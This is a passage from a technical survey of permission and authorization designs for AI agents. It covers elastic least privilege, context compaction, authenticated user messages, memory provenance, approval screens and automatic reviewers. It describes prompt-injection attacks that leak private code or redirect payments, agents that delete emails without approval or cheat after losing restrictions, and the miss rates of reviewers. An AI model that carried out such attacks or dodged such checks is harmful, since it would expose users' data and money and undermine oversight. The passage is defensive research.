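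The Rule of Two would allow one session to write both notes, because without the web page only two properties remain. But that session could pass budget information to Carla by mistake, so it is still safer to write the notes in separate sessions.

Splitting also makes the assistant less adaptable. If the supplier's page listed a part as no longer available, the web session would have no field in which to report it. Meta describes a single-session alternative in which an agent can browse the web first, then permanently turn off outward communication before it opens internal systems. Ana's assistant could read everything it needed in that order and write both drafts, but Ana would have to check and send them herself.

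### Elastic least privilege

The Rule of Two gives the same answer for the first minute of access and the sixtieth, and it is silent about how much an agent holds below the limit. Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege to fill this gap. Under their scheme, an agent pays for every permission beyond a small basic set for as long as it holds it. The main parts are:

- The baseline is the authority the agent always has, at no cost.
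- The envelope is the most it can acquire unless its owner changes the policy.
- The ceiling consists of operations and combinations that the organisation forbids at any price, including the combination in the Rule of Two.
- A lease is the period for which the agent may hold an added permission.
- The budget is an allowance that refills steadily and pays for added permissions by the minute.

An issuer outside the model grants the credentials and tracks the agent's budget. In the suggested scale, permission to read has a weight of 1, to write 3, and to administer 9. Stronger permissions also have shorter leases, with a limit of 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. The agent can return either permission early, and it then immediately stops using the budget for that permission. The issuer withdraws a permission when its lease runs out, and withdraws all the added permissions if the budget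 reaches zero.

The price also depends on how close the session is to a forbidden combination. If p is the share of that combination the session already has, counting what the new permission would add, the issuer multiplies the cost by

1/(1 − p)

With one of the three properties in the Rule of Two, p is one third and the multiplier is 1.5. With two properties, the multiplier is 3. The formula has no finite value for all three, and the issuer refuses such a request before calculating a price. The multiplier applies to every added permission the agent holds, so gaining another property also raises the price of permissions added earlier. An agent therefore cannot reduce the total price by building up a dangerous combination through small requests.

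Repetition raises the price further. Each earlier request, even a refused one, adds to the cost of the next, and the addition fades with time. The full charge per minute is

multiplier × sum of (weight × repetition factor)

where the sum covers all the added permissions the agent currently holds. If the budget can't support a request that is otherwise allowed, the issuer passes it to the owner.

### Why properties persist

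Suppose Ana's assistant reads the budget, returns its permission to do so, and then asks to fetch a web page. It can no longer access the budget, but the figures are still in its context window, and the page could contain an instruction to send them somewhere. The issuer therefore keeps a list of every property the session has had. Returning a permission ends the charge for it but leaves "sensitive data" on the list. Likewise, "untrusted input" stays on the list after the assistant has finished with a web page.

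The list lasts until the system discards the session's whole context window, memory and stored copies. Sub-agents inherit the list, and an agent cannot avoid it by asking for a new session, because only the owner can start a new task. Writing a summary partway through the session does not clear the list, because the summary may repeat the sensitive text or the instruction.

These lasting properties are simpler than the labels in FIDES. They record that private data has entered the session but not which file it came from or who may read it. In the case of Ana's note, once the assistant has opened the plan and the supplier's page, the ceiling would block any email, even one to Ben that drew only on the plan. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The owner can approve a one-time exception, or a trusted component can prepare safe input for a separate session, as with the fixed-format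 date.

The weights would also do little to keep the assistant away from the salary file, because Parkinson and colleagues base a permission's weight on what it can change, not on how confidential the data is. If the plan and the salary file are both labeled "sensitive", permission to read either one has the same weight. Ana would need to keep the salary file outside the envelope.

### The worked example

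Parkinson and colleagues apply the scheme to the coding assistant described earlier. The baseline lets the assistant read issues in two public repositories, A and D, so its sessions start with untrusted input. The budget holds 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute.

In one task, the assistant has to fix a failing build in repository A:

1. At minute 40, it asks to read A's code. The weight is 1 and the multiplier 1.5, so this costs 1.5 units a minute.
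2. At minute 46, it has found the fault and asks to write. Writing to a public repository is an outward channel, so the multiplier rises to 3. With a small charge for repetition, the two permissions together cost about 14 units a minute.
3. At minute 52, it has uploaded the fix and returns both permissions.

The total is 93 units, and the assistant could write for six minutes. If it had asked for both permissions at the start and kept them for 20 minutes, the total would have been 240 units. Much of the difference comes from returning them promptly. An assistant that took both at minute 40 and gave them up at minute 52 would have accumulated 12 units a minute for 12 minutes, or 144 units.

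Another task replays the attack that Invariant Labs reported, in which a planted instruction makes an agent publish private code. The assistant reads the instruction while summarizing public issues in repository D, and from minute 92 it asks to read one more private repository every minute. Each request takes more units than the last, and with eight repositories open the assistant is using 49.3 units a minute, up from 3.5. At minute 96, it also tries to publish through D. The issuer refuses because publishing would complete the forbidden combination.

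At minute 100, the assistant requests access to a ninth repository, which the budget cannot cover. The issuer combines this request and the next 21 into one question for the owner, who sees an agent asking for access to 22 private repositories to summarize some issues. The budget runs out just after minute 110, and the issuer withdraws all eight permissions, more than 40 minutes before their leases would have ended. When the assistant tries to publish again at minute 125, the issuer still refuses, because the assistant has read private code during the session.

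As Parkinson and colleagues say, the ceiling prevented the leak. The budget limited the attack to eight repositories, with access to each lasting 11 to 18 minutes, but the assistant could read a great deal of code in that time. If misuse of a permission can't be undone, they advise placing that permission under the ceiling or requiring approval for each use.

They also prove a limit on the total authority an agent can hold above its baseline. Starting from a full budget, and without extra credit from the owner, an agent in this example has at most

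600 + 5 × 60 = 900

units to spend over an hour. Before any charge for repetition, that would pay for reading five private repositories for the whole hour at a multiplier of 3. The proof assumes that the properties are labelled correctly and that every route by which the agent can act passes through the issuer. A password stored inside one of its tools would break the second assumption. Revocation also takes some time to reach every service, so the agent may briefly exceed the limit, which is the problem of stale authority again.

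### From prices for people to prices for agents

Charging for risky access was first proposed for human users. In 2004, JASON, a scientific advisory panel, reviewed the classification of secret information for the US Department of Defense. Secrecy News' *JASON PANEL CALLS FOR "RADICAL CHANGE" OF CLASSIFICATION SYSTEM* (2004) reported the panel's finding that some military users were so dissatisfied with the system that they were opting out of it. The panel wanted access decisions to be based on the risk of each transaction. As The Washington Times (2004) described the proposal, showing a cleared person a document once on a secure screen is less risky than handing over a paper copy.

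JASON suggested measuring this risk in tokens. According to Parkinson and colleagues, one token stood for the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance see one document on screen for one day. Riskier access would use more tokens, employees might receive a new supply each year, and managers would have to approve extra risk. Later researchers added a market in which employees could buy tokens, and a form of role-based access control in which users' permissions drew on a periodic budget.

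These schemes asked people to weigh a price before each piece of work, which their designers recognised as a burden. Users might also spend whatever remained at the end of a period to avoid losing it. An agent can compare prices at every step without tiring, and it has little reason to rush to use up a budget that refills every minute. But these schemes relied on people economising to avoid an audit. An agent has no such motive, so the issuer has to withdraw its permissions when the budget runs out.

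Nobody has tested elastic least privilege on working agents. Parkinson and colleagues chose the weights and other settings to make their example clear, and its figures come from a short simulation. The careful repair of the build shows the behavior the scheme would reward if an agent responded to prices. The earlier test of privilege labels gives some reason to doubt that agents would respond, since the labels mostly just delayed the choice of a powerful tool.

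Prices could also have unwanted effects. An agent might fail at a task because it was saving its budget. Through an injected instruction, an attacker could exhaust the budget to block legitimate work, or use the prices to find out which files are sensitive. To test whether prices help, Parkinson and colleagues suggest comparing agents under four conditions: no information about privilege, an instruction to use as little privilege as possible, visible prices alone, and visible prices with an enforced budget. Even if agents ignored the prices, the issuer would still enforce the ceiling, the leases and the budget.

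## Preserving the user's instructions across long sessions

A system that derives permissions from Ana's request has to identify which words are hers. This is easy at the start of a session, when the context window contains little besides her message. But suppose she tells the assistant early on to leave money out of anything it writes to Carla, and it then spends hours reading files, comparing drafts and looking up dates. Eventually the text outgrows the context window. In a process called compaction, the runtime then has a model summarize the earlier part, discards the original and continues from the summary. As *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains, information that compaction discards no longer reaches the model in later steps.

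Compaction can remove an instruction that restricted the agent. It can also put text that Ana never wrote where an authorization system looks for her words.

### Lost restrictions

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested an agent that was told to suggest emails for deletion but delete none without the user's permission. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction, which replaces earlier conversation with a summary. After compaction, when the user sent a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The summary had omitted the restriction in 28 of those 30. Restating the restriction in the next message reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13, so losing the instruction was not the only cause.

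In a wider set of tests by Wang and colleagues, summaries retained only 17% of such instructions on average. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found a rate of 81% in 44 real coding sessions. The conditions were very different, since Wang and colleagues mostly used smaller open-weight models and inserted the instructions into long transcripts, many of which they had assembled from separate conversations.

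In the real sessions, summaries dropped 6.2% of the requirements for what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Ana's instruction about money belongs to the last group. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and that it can continue without a restriction.

The losses also build up, because each summary draws on the one before. In a benchmark where agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, even though the runtime's instructions were to include constraints. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. The missing rules don't explain why agents cheated, since the cheating began before the first compaction.

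Wang and colleagues built a component that stores the user's restrictions separately and appends them to the summary. This raised retention above 90%. *RECAP* (2026) uses a simpler method that keeps the original task prompt and adds the summary as a new user message. That would preserve Ana's first message, but not an instruction she gave an hour later. It would also present the model's summary as if she had typed it.

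### A summary in the user's place

Progent writes a policy from the user's request, which it takes to be the latest user message. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) examined what that message is after compaction. In all 1,108 automatic compactions the researchers recorded, 100 in Anthropic's Claude Code and 1,008 in OpenAI's Codex, the product inserted the model's summary as a user message. The researchers had lowered the products' limits to make compaction happen more often, but this is unlikely to affect where the summary goes. The code of eight other agent products inserts summaries the same way.

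In one example, a user asks a banking agent about his spending in March. The agent reads a transaction record in which an attacker has planted a request for a transfer. Progent blocks the transfer because answering a question about spending does not require one. The runtime then compacts the session into a summary that lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work. At the next request, Progent uses the summary to derive a new policy that permits one transfer to the attacker's account. Progent enforces both policies correctly, but the second is based on text the user did not write.

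This failure can occur only if the policy changes during the session. Progent's own integrations write one policy per session, which a summary can't alter. Fei and colleagues made Progent write a new policy for each request because agents with a fixed policy completed the second of two tasks in only 7 of 60 sessions, compared with 41 of 60 without one. Their results therefore apply to a modified Progent, although an agent that serves many requests would need a similar change.

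Sixteen of 30 policies named the attacker's account when the summary was a user message, but none of 28 did when the same text appeared as a tool result.

Stating the payee in advance did not prevent the problem. In another test, the session went as follows:

1. The user gives the landlord's account number and asks what a notice says.
2. The notice, which an attacker wrote, states a different account number as a plain fact.
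3. The runtime compacts the session.
4. The user asks the agent to pay this month's rent.

The table shows how many of the resulting policies would have allowed a payment to the attacker's account.

| Source of the policy | GPT-4o wrote the policy | GPT-5.5 wrote the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | 290 of 320 (91%) | 189 of 320 (59%) |
| User's own messages | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 |

When policies were based on the summary, GPT-5.4-mini sent the rent to the attacker's account in 33 of 80 runs. Using only the user's latest message would not have helped. The request to pay the rent contains no account number, so the policy did not restrict the recipient in any session.

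The models that wrote the summaries were good at noticing planted instructions. When the notice contained an instruction instead of a plain account number, the models flagged the number as suspicious in all 159 summaries that retained it, and none of the policies allowed the payment. They flagged it in only 30 of 319 summaries when the notice just stated the number.

Leaving account numbers out of summaries is only a partial remedy. In 918 cases where the summary omitted the attacker's account number, email address or web address, the policy never named it. But a policy can still allow payments to any recipient. Of 410 banking policies based on summaries without the account number, 78 would have allowed the attacker's transfer.

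### The limit of checking text alone

A plain account number looks the same whether a landlord or an attacker wrote it. Fei and colleagues derive a limit for any authorization system that sees only text, with no separate record of who wrote which part. Let p_L be the probability that its policy allows a payment to the account in a legitimate record, and p_A the probability when an attacker wrote the record. Then

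p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

Here P_L and P_A give the probability that the system reads each possible text in the two cases. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much these probabilities differ. It is 0 if each text has the same probability in both cases, and 1 if no text can occur in both.

For example, suppose the distance is 0.2. A system that accepts 90% of genuine notices must then accept at least 70% of forged ones. If the attacker imitates genuine notices perfectly, the distance is 0 and the system accepts both at the same rate. The system could refuse every notice, but then the user could never pay an account given in one.

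The proof is that the system's decisions depend only on the text, so they can't differ more between the two cases than the texts do. A better summary or a more capable model does not change the limit, because it works from the same text. In principle some system can reach the limit, but it would need the exact probability of each text in both cases. Planted instructions are easier to catch because genuine notices rarely need to contain instructions for an AI model.

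### Authenticating what the user typed

The remedy proposed by Fei and colleagues gives the agent and the policy generator different inputs. The agent reads the summary, while the policy generator receives only what the user typed and the output of any tools the organisation has chosen to trust. For user messages, the gate works like this:

1. When a message arrives, the runtime numbers it and attaches a tag, a short code computed from the session, the number, the origin and the exact text with a secret key. Nobody without the key can produce a valid tag.
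2. At compaction, a trusted component copies every tagged message unchanged and in order. It then computes a second code over the whole list. A model can summarize everything else for the agent.
3. Before the next policy is written, the gate checks every tag, the code for the list and the order of the messages. It also checks that the list contains as many messages as the runtime has tagged, and that nobody has used the list before.
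4. If every check succeeds, the gate passes the messages to the policy generator. If any check fails, it installs an empty policy that permits no tool calls.

Tags alone would not be enough. Suppose Ana asks the agent to send Carla a message and later cancels the request. Both of Ana's instructions have valid tags, so an attacker who could remove the cancellation would restore the earlier permission. The count in step 3 detects the removal. Checking the order prevents an attacker from repeating an old request or moving it after the cancellation.

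With the gate, Ana's instruction to leave money out of messages to Carla would reach the policy generator word for word. The generator would still have to turn it into a rule. Progent's rules restrict tools and their arguments, so they can't easily limit what a sentence reveals.

Fei and colleagues re-ran 40 attacked AgentDojo sessions with and without the gate. In the table, "user message" and "tool result" refer to where the agent finds the summary.

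| Source of the policy | What the agent reads | Policies naming the attacker | Attacks completed | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Summary as user message | 18 | 7 | 9 |
| Latest message only | Summary as tool result | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Gate | Summary as user message | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Gate | Summary as tool result | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Gate | User's messages only | 0 | 1 | 26 |
| Request, without compaction | Full transcript | 1 | 2 | 27 |

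The attack that succeeded through the gate had also succeeded without compaction. When the agent read the summary, no attack succeeded, but five or six of the 40 policies would still have allowed one because the user's request did not specify the recipient. With 40 sessions in each condition, a true success rate of about 7% could still produce no successful attacks.

Moving the summary out of the user's position did almost as well as the gate here, with no completed attacks and 18 tasks completed instead of 19. But in the rent test, this simpler method discards the account number the user gave earlier.

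The researchers also attacked the gate in eight ways, including repeating, reordering and deleting messages. In 608 trials, it either passed on the user's exact messages or denied everything. The checks took at most 0.4 milliseconds per request.

OpenAI uses a simpler form of the idea in Codex, whose automatic reviewer keeps the user's messages separate from the summary. Since 15 October 2026, the reviewer has attributed summaries to the assistant. When Fei and colleagues added a false claim to a summary that the user wanted to pay the attacker, the earlier version of the reviewer approved 5 of 33 calls and the later one approved none. Their version of this filter gave the policy generator the same text as the gate in all 40 sessions, but it accepted old messages that an attacker had copied into a file the agent could write to. If the runtime stores the user's messages where the agent can't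 change them, it doesn't need the tags.

The gate cannot settle cases where the user leaves a decision to a document. If Ana asks the assistant to pay whatever account appears on an invoice, her authenticated words contain no account number, and the limit on text-only checks applies to the invoice. Someone would have to authenticate the invoice's source, for instance with a supplier's signature. Text that Ana pastes into her message also counts as hers. Progent can also extend its policy from tool results during a task. In 8 of 80 sessions, this added a payment to the attacker's account before any compaction.

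The evidence for the gate comes from a single preprint by its designers. They registered their main experiments in advance, which makes selective reporting less likely, but they tested the gate on replayed benchmark sessions rather than in a working product. Most of the main runs used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, as the agent. The tests of summaries from newer models and the observations of Claude Code and Codex are better evidence that current products face the underlying problem.

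### Keeping labels from one request to the next

Later requests often depend on earlier results as well as on earlier instructions. Suppose the assistant finds a delivery date for Ana on the supplier's page on Monday, and on Thursday she asks it to send Carla "the date we found". If the runtime puts the stored page back in the context window, the assistant is exposed again to any instruction planted in it. If the runtime hides everything from Monday, the assistant cannot tell that it already has the date.

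Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe an agent that plans with descriptions of stored results instead of their contents. It handles each request in five steps:

1. The planning model receives the new request, records of earlier requests and a description of each stored result. Monday's result might appear as "delivery date, found for the status note".
2. It writes a complete plan in a restricted language. The plan can retrieve stored results, call tools, consult an isolated model, show text to the user, choose between branches and repeat steps.
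3. Ordinary code works out the labels of all the data in the plan and rejects any forbidden flow before a tool runs.
4. Other code carries out the plan exactly. If a step fails, the request ends, and the planning model does not get to revise the plan.
5. The runtime stores each new result with its label, and the label returns whenever a later plan retrieves that result.

The checks in step 3 also cover what a decision reveals, which FIDES's guarantee does not. A meeting invitation that depends on the budget therefore receives the budget's restrictions.

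To test SPA over several requests, Girrens and Wang split each of AgentDojo's 97 tasks into two to five successive requests. They used GPT-5.4-nano as the planner. The completion rates below are for runs without an attack.

| Test | Label checks | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request per task | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| One request per task | On | 29.0% | 0.0% |
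| Several requests per task | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Several requests per task | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Fixing the plan in advance stopped nearly all these attacks, even without label checks. In the single-request test, the label checks stopped the remaining four, which were three unauthorized transfers and a password change. In the test with several requests, AgentDojo counted two attacks as successful even though SPA had rejected the plan.

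Most of the lost tasks failed because SPA blocked untrusted data from reaching a tool that required trusted input. Ana's delivery date is also untrusted because it came from the supplier's page. If the mail tool accepted only trusted input, SPA would block the date from being sent to Carla, and Ana would have no way to endorse it. Girrens and Wang suggest allowing endorsement after an explicit check, or setting different requirements for different arguments.

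Hiding the stored contents did little to hinder their reuse. When an earlier request had stored the necessary result, later plans retrieved it in 95.4% of cases with the checks off and 89.9% with them on. Counting cases where the earlier request stored nothing as failures lowers these rates to 80.1% and 73.4%.

There is less evidence that SPA stops attacks that lie dormant between requests. When the researchers let the planning model read stored contents, which SPA is designed to prevent, the attack success rate rose only from 0.3% to 0.6%, but they acknowledge that the benchmark's attacks were not designed to exploit stored data. SPA also assumes that each request comes from the user. If a runtime presented a compaction summary as a user request, SPA would trust it.

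### Permissions that memory creates

A compaction summary usually lasts for one session, but an agent's long-term memory may last for months. Suppose Ana lets Carla see the budget for a meeting in May and withdraws the permission afterwards. If the assistant's memory records only that Carla may see the budget, it preserves a permission that no longer exists. This can happen without an attack, and even if the token that allowed the access expired long ago.

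*Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) introduces a benchmark for this kind of error. One component writes a memory from a history in which permissions change, and another uses that memory to act on a later request. A ledger hidden from both determines whether the action was authorized, so the test can distinguish a false memory from the misuse of an accurate one. Similar errors can occur in summaries. Fei and colleagues cite a Codex user who reported that a summary had recorded the assistant's own plan as something the user had authorized.

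A memory can also make a source seem more authoritative than it was. The supplier's page might state that Carla handles budget questions. If the assistant saves that sentence without its source, it may later read like a fact that Ana confirmed. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) classifies each statement by whether the memory omits it, preserves its limits or gives it more authority than the source had. Omissions have their own category because a system could avoid exaggerating authority by storing nothing.

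*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that memory may preserve information but must not give it more authority than its source had. The system records the source of each memory when writing it and checks that source before any high-risk tool call. This depends on the source records staying intact. The tests mainly cover one agent taking direct actions, so they provide little evidence about memory shared by several customers or a series of low-risk calls that together cause serious harm.

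Information from an untrusted source is sometimes correct and useful. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) lets such information support an action if two independent, trusted parties confirm it or the user authorizes that particular action. Two copies of the same web page would not count. Ana's assistant could remember a new bank account from the supplier's page, but could not pay money into it until, for example, the firm's supplier register and the bank had both confirmed it.

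These rules restrict what a memory can authorize, but a memory also influences which permitted action the agent chooses. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, points out that narrowing an agent's credentials does not help if a poisoned memory leads it to use an authorized tool that is wrong for the situation. Accidental errors in memory can have the same effect. If the assistant wrongly remembers that Ben has left the project, it may pass every permission check and still send the status note only to Carla.

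## Human approval and the cost of refusals

Ana would notice that Ben's name was missing if the runtime showed her the note before sending it. Asking for her approval also lets her supply facts that no policy contains, such as whom she wants to include and whether Carla should hear why a milestone is late. She can also make an exception, such as declassifying one sentence from the budget, if her employer has given her that authority. Without approval, an enforcement point that can't decide has to refuse, and the note may never go out. But approval only helps if Ana reads the request first, and people tend to read requests less carefully as they receive more of them, which is known as approval fatigue.

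### The 93% figure

Research on agent permissions often cites a report that users approved 93% of permission prompts. Parkinson and colleagues cite it when they argue that narrow grants shift the burden to users, who then approve broad increases to get on with their work. The figure comes from a single sentence in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a post about the company's coding agent. Anthropic gives no sample size, period or method. It reported a rate of 97% in a later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), again without explaining how it counted.

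Neither figure shows that users approve dangerous commands. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, an attentive person will approve those 97. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approved 99.1% of the requests in one sample. To measure fatigue, researchers have to know which requests were dangerous and count how many of them users approved.

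In an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The study is much better evidence of fatigue than the 93% figure, though it may exaggerate the problem. The testers had no files of their own at risk, and those who saw 50 prompts may have differed from those who saw fewer.

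People did far better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), which tested 113 participants without professional software backgrounds on everyday tasks. Each supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, and another relied on a model to review them. The third wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

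Yan's figures imply that people who judged each action blocked about 60% of the excessive ones. The automatic reviewer blocked about 54%, a difference that could be due to chance, and the standing rules blocked about 40%. Seven of the 18 requests were bad, which probably made it easier for participants to stay alert than in a long session with only one bad request. They had also just practised on examples.

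The standing rules reduced prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 per person, but participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which deferred the decision to a later prompt. They then approved most of the excessive actions they were asked about. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133.

Users who tire of prompts can also turn them off. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and that experienced users do so more often. Fatigue or growing trust could explain the difference. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that habit and pressure to deliver can also lead people to approve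 request after request.

### What a useful request shows

Approval prompts are hard to judge when they show a command without its effects. A request to run a setup script looks routine, for instance, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports and found that uninformative prompts were a factor in 31 and automatic approval in 80.

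A request to send "status note" to Carla has the same fault. Carla is an expected recipient, and the request doesn't show that the note draws on the budget. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. After reading a planted instruction, the agent builds the attachment from raw invoice rows. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so a person can't see the problem without knowing how the agent made the file.

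Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, that connects the pending action to the earlier steps behind it. It quotes the user's original restriction, shows the exact action, states the combined effect, and links each claim to a recorded event. A request for Ana could look like this:

| Part of the request | What Ana sees |
|---|---|
| Her instruction | "Leave money out of anything you write to Carla" |
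| Action | Send one email, with its full text |
| Recipient | Carla, outside the company |
| Data | Text written after reading the project plan and the budget |
| Sources that may have prompted it | Ana's request and the supplier's web page, which is untrusted |
| Can she undo it? | No |

The last row is included because *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether the user can recover from an action. The runtime should fill in every row from its own records, not from the assistant's description. Ana's approval should be valid only once and only for this message, like the single-use credentials for payments.

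Hossain and colleagues tested four screens on 80 volunteers, 20 per screen. Each volunteer judged six harmless requests and six that broke the user's restrictions.

| Screen | Forbidden requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
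| Consent ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The ledger arranges the same facts as the log differently, and its advantage over the log is uncertain. After adjustment, volunteers approved 7.9 percentage points fewer forbidden requests with the ledger than with the log, but the plausible range runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Volunteers also took about twice as long with the fuller screens as with the short description, so the fuller screens suit a few important decisions better than hundreds of routine ones.

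The volunteers saw correct information, but a working system would have to produce that information itself. In a separate test, the ledger's monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. If the monitor misses the budget, Ana's request will look harmless.

### Asking less often

Ana could give each request more attention if there were fewer of them. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes Prudentia, an agent built on FIDES, the system that labels data and hides untrusted text from the planning model. Prudentia tries to choose steps that satisfy the policy, so fewer need a person's approval.

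Kolluri and colleagues propose two measures of how much an agent depends on people. Let v be the number of tool calls in a task that the policy does not allow without approval. Then

approval load = sum of v over all completed tasks

TCR@k = tasks completed with v ≤ k ÷ all tasks

The task completion rate TCR@k is the percentage of tasks that an agent completes with at most k approvals. If an agent attempts five tasks and completes four, with 0, 0, 1 and 3 approvals, its approval load is 4, its TCR@0 is 40%, its TCR@1 is 60% and its TCR@3 is 80%. The load excludes failed tasks, so an agent could lower it by failing at the tasks that need the most approvals, and a lower load is an improvement only if the completion rate does not fall.

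FIDES doesn't give its planning model the rules that the runtime will enforce, so the model may open an untrusted document unnecessarily and then need approval for every later call that requires a trusted context window. Prudentia gives the model the policy for each tool and the current label of its context window. Before the model opens hidden text, it has to justify doing so and list the calls it plans to make next. It can then ask the user to endorse the text, or open it without endorsement if none of the planned calls requires a trusted context window.

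In one example, a user asks the agent to work through a ten-item to-do list in a harmless email. Each item requires a call that untrusted text is not allowed to influence. If the agent opens the email without the user's endorsement, the context window becomes untrusted and the user has to approve all ten calls. If the user endorses the email, the agent can treat it as trusted and make the calls without asking again. The user then makes one decision instead of ten, so v falls from 10 to 1.

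A single approval that replaces ten matters more than any one of them. If an attacker has added an eleventh item to the email and the user only skims it, the agent can carry out that item without another check. Separate approvals would give the user a second chance to notice the addition, though the user may not look closely at the eleventh prompt in a row.

Prudentia has no similar way to declassify a whole document. Kolluri and colleagues left it out because whether private information can be shared depends heavily on the situation. They prefer to have the user approve individual calls. If Ana declassified the budget to send one figure to an accountant, the assistant could later quote the rest to Carla.

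On AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9 percentage points more tasks than FIDES without any approval. This result came from o3-mini, a small reasoning model:

| Agent | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|
| Basic agent, approval for every consequential call | 24.3% |
| Basic agent with label checks | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

The largest reduction in approvals came with another model, o4-mini. Prudentia's approval load was 19.2, about half of FIDES's 36.8. Its overall completion rate with unlimited approvals was slightly lower (73.2% compared with 75.7%), so some of the reduction may come from tasks it failed to finish. The reduction was much smaller with o3-mini, where the reported figures imply a load of about 17 for Prudentia and 18.8 for FIDES.

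Prudentia needed no approvals on WASP, a benchmark in which agents use simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, and no attack succeeded. The users' tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, which the agent could do without reading what strangers had written, so it never had to endorse anything. Ana's assistant would often need to read an untrusted page before deciding what to do.

In these experiments, Kolluri and colleagues counted the calls that broke policy without asking anyone to approve them. They assumed that a person would approve the harmless calls and, for AgentDojo, stop those caused by an attack. The first assumption is reasonable for tasks that the agent completed correctly. The second looks optimistic, given how many dangerous commands Anthropic's testers approved, though people might do better with fewer requests.

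### Automatic reviewers

A model can also handle approvals instead of a person. Claude Code's version is auto mode, which by 12 November 2026 was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review.

Anthropic's reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not read tool results, where an attacker could plant instructions, or the agent's own explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. A quick check flags suspicious calls, and a slower one reconsiders them. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but interpreted the user's words as approving more than they did.

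OpenAI's reviewer examines only requests to act outside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 of which needed review and would otherwise have gone to a person. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test of Claude Code, found much higher error rates than the developers did. It used requests that were deliberately unclear about what the agent should change or how much. The table compares the two sets of results.

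| Test | Harmful actions the reviewer allowed | Harmless actions it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, actions from employees' sessions | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Trębacz and colleagues, invented cases of overreach and real requests | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Ji and colleagues, ambiguous requests | 70.3% | 31.9% |

The miss rate in the ambiguous test rises to 81.0% if it includes actions that Claude Code allowed without sending them to the reviewer. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the kind of request and do not consider the two results contradictory. Anthropic's figure also comes from only 52 actions. The refusals in OpenAI's 0.9% were of requests that users had approved, and some of those refusals may have been right.

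Both developers have since reported changes. After the safety company Apollo Research tested Anthropic's reviewer with synthetic attacks, Anthropic gave the reviewer more information about the user's files and where data would go. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In the experiment with paid testers, the reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that people had seen. Trębacz and colleagues write that OpenAI was fixing cases in which testers had misled its reviewer, but they don't expect such systems to provide guarantees.

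Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare the two products on prompt injection. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. The result is weak evidence of how well Anthropic's reviewer works, because attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models without a reviewer. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the comparison. Willison (2026) said he wanted more independent confirmation of the Claude results.

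### Judging effects, and recovering from a refusal

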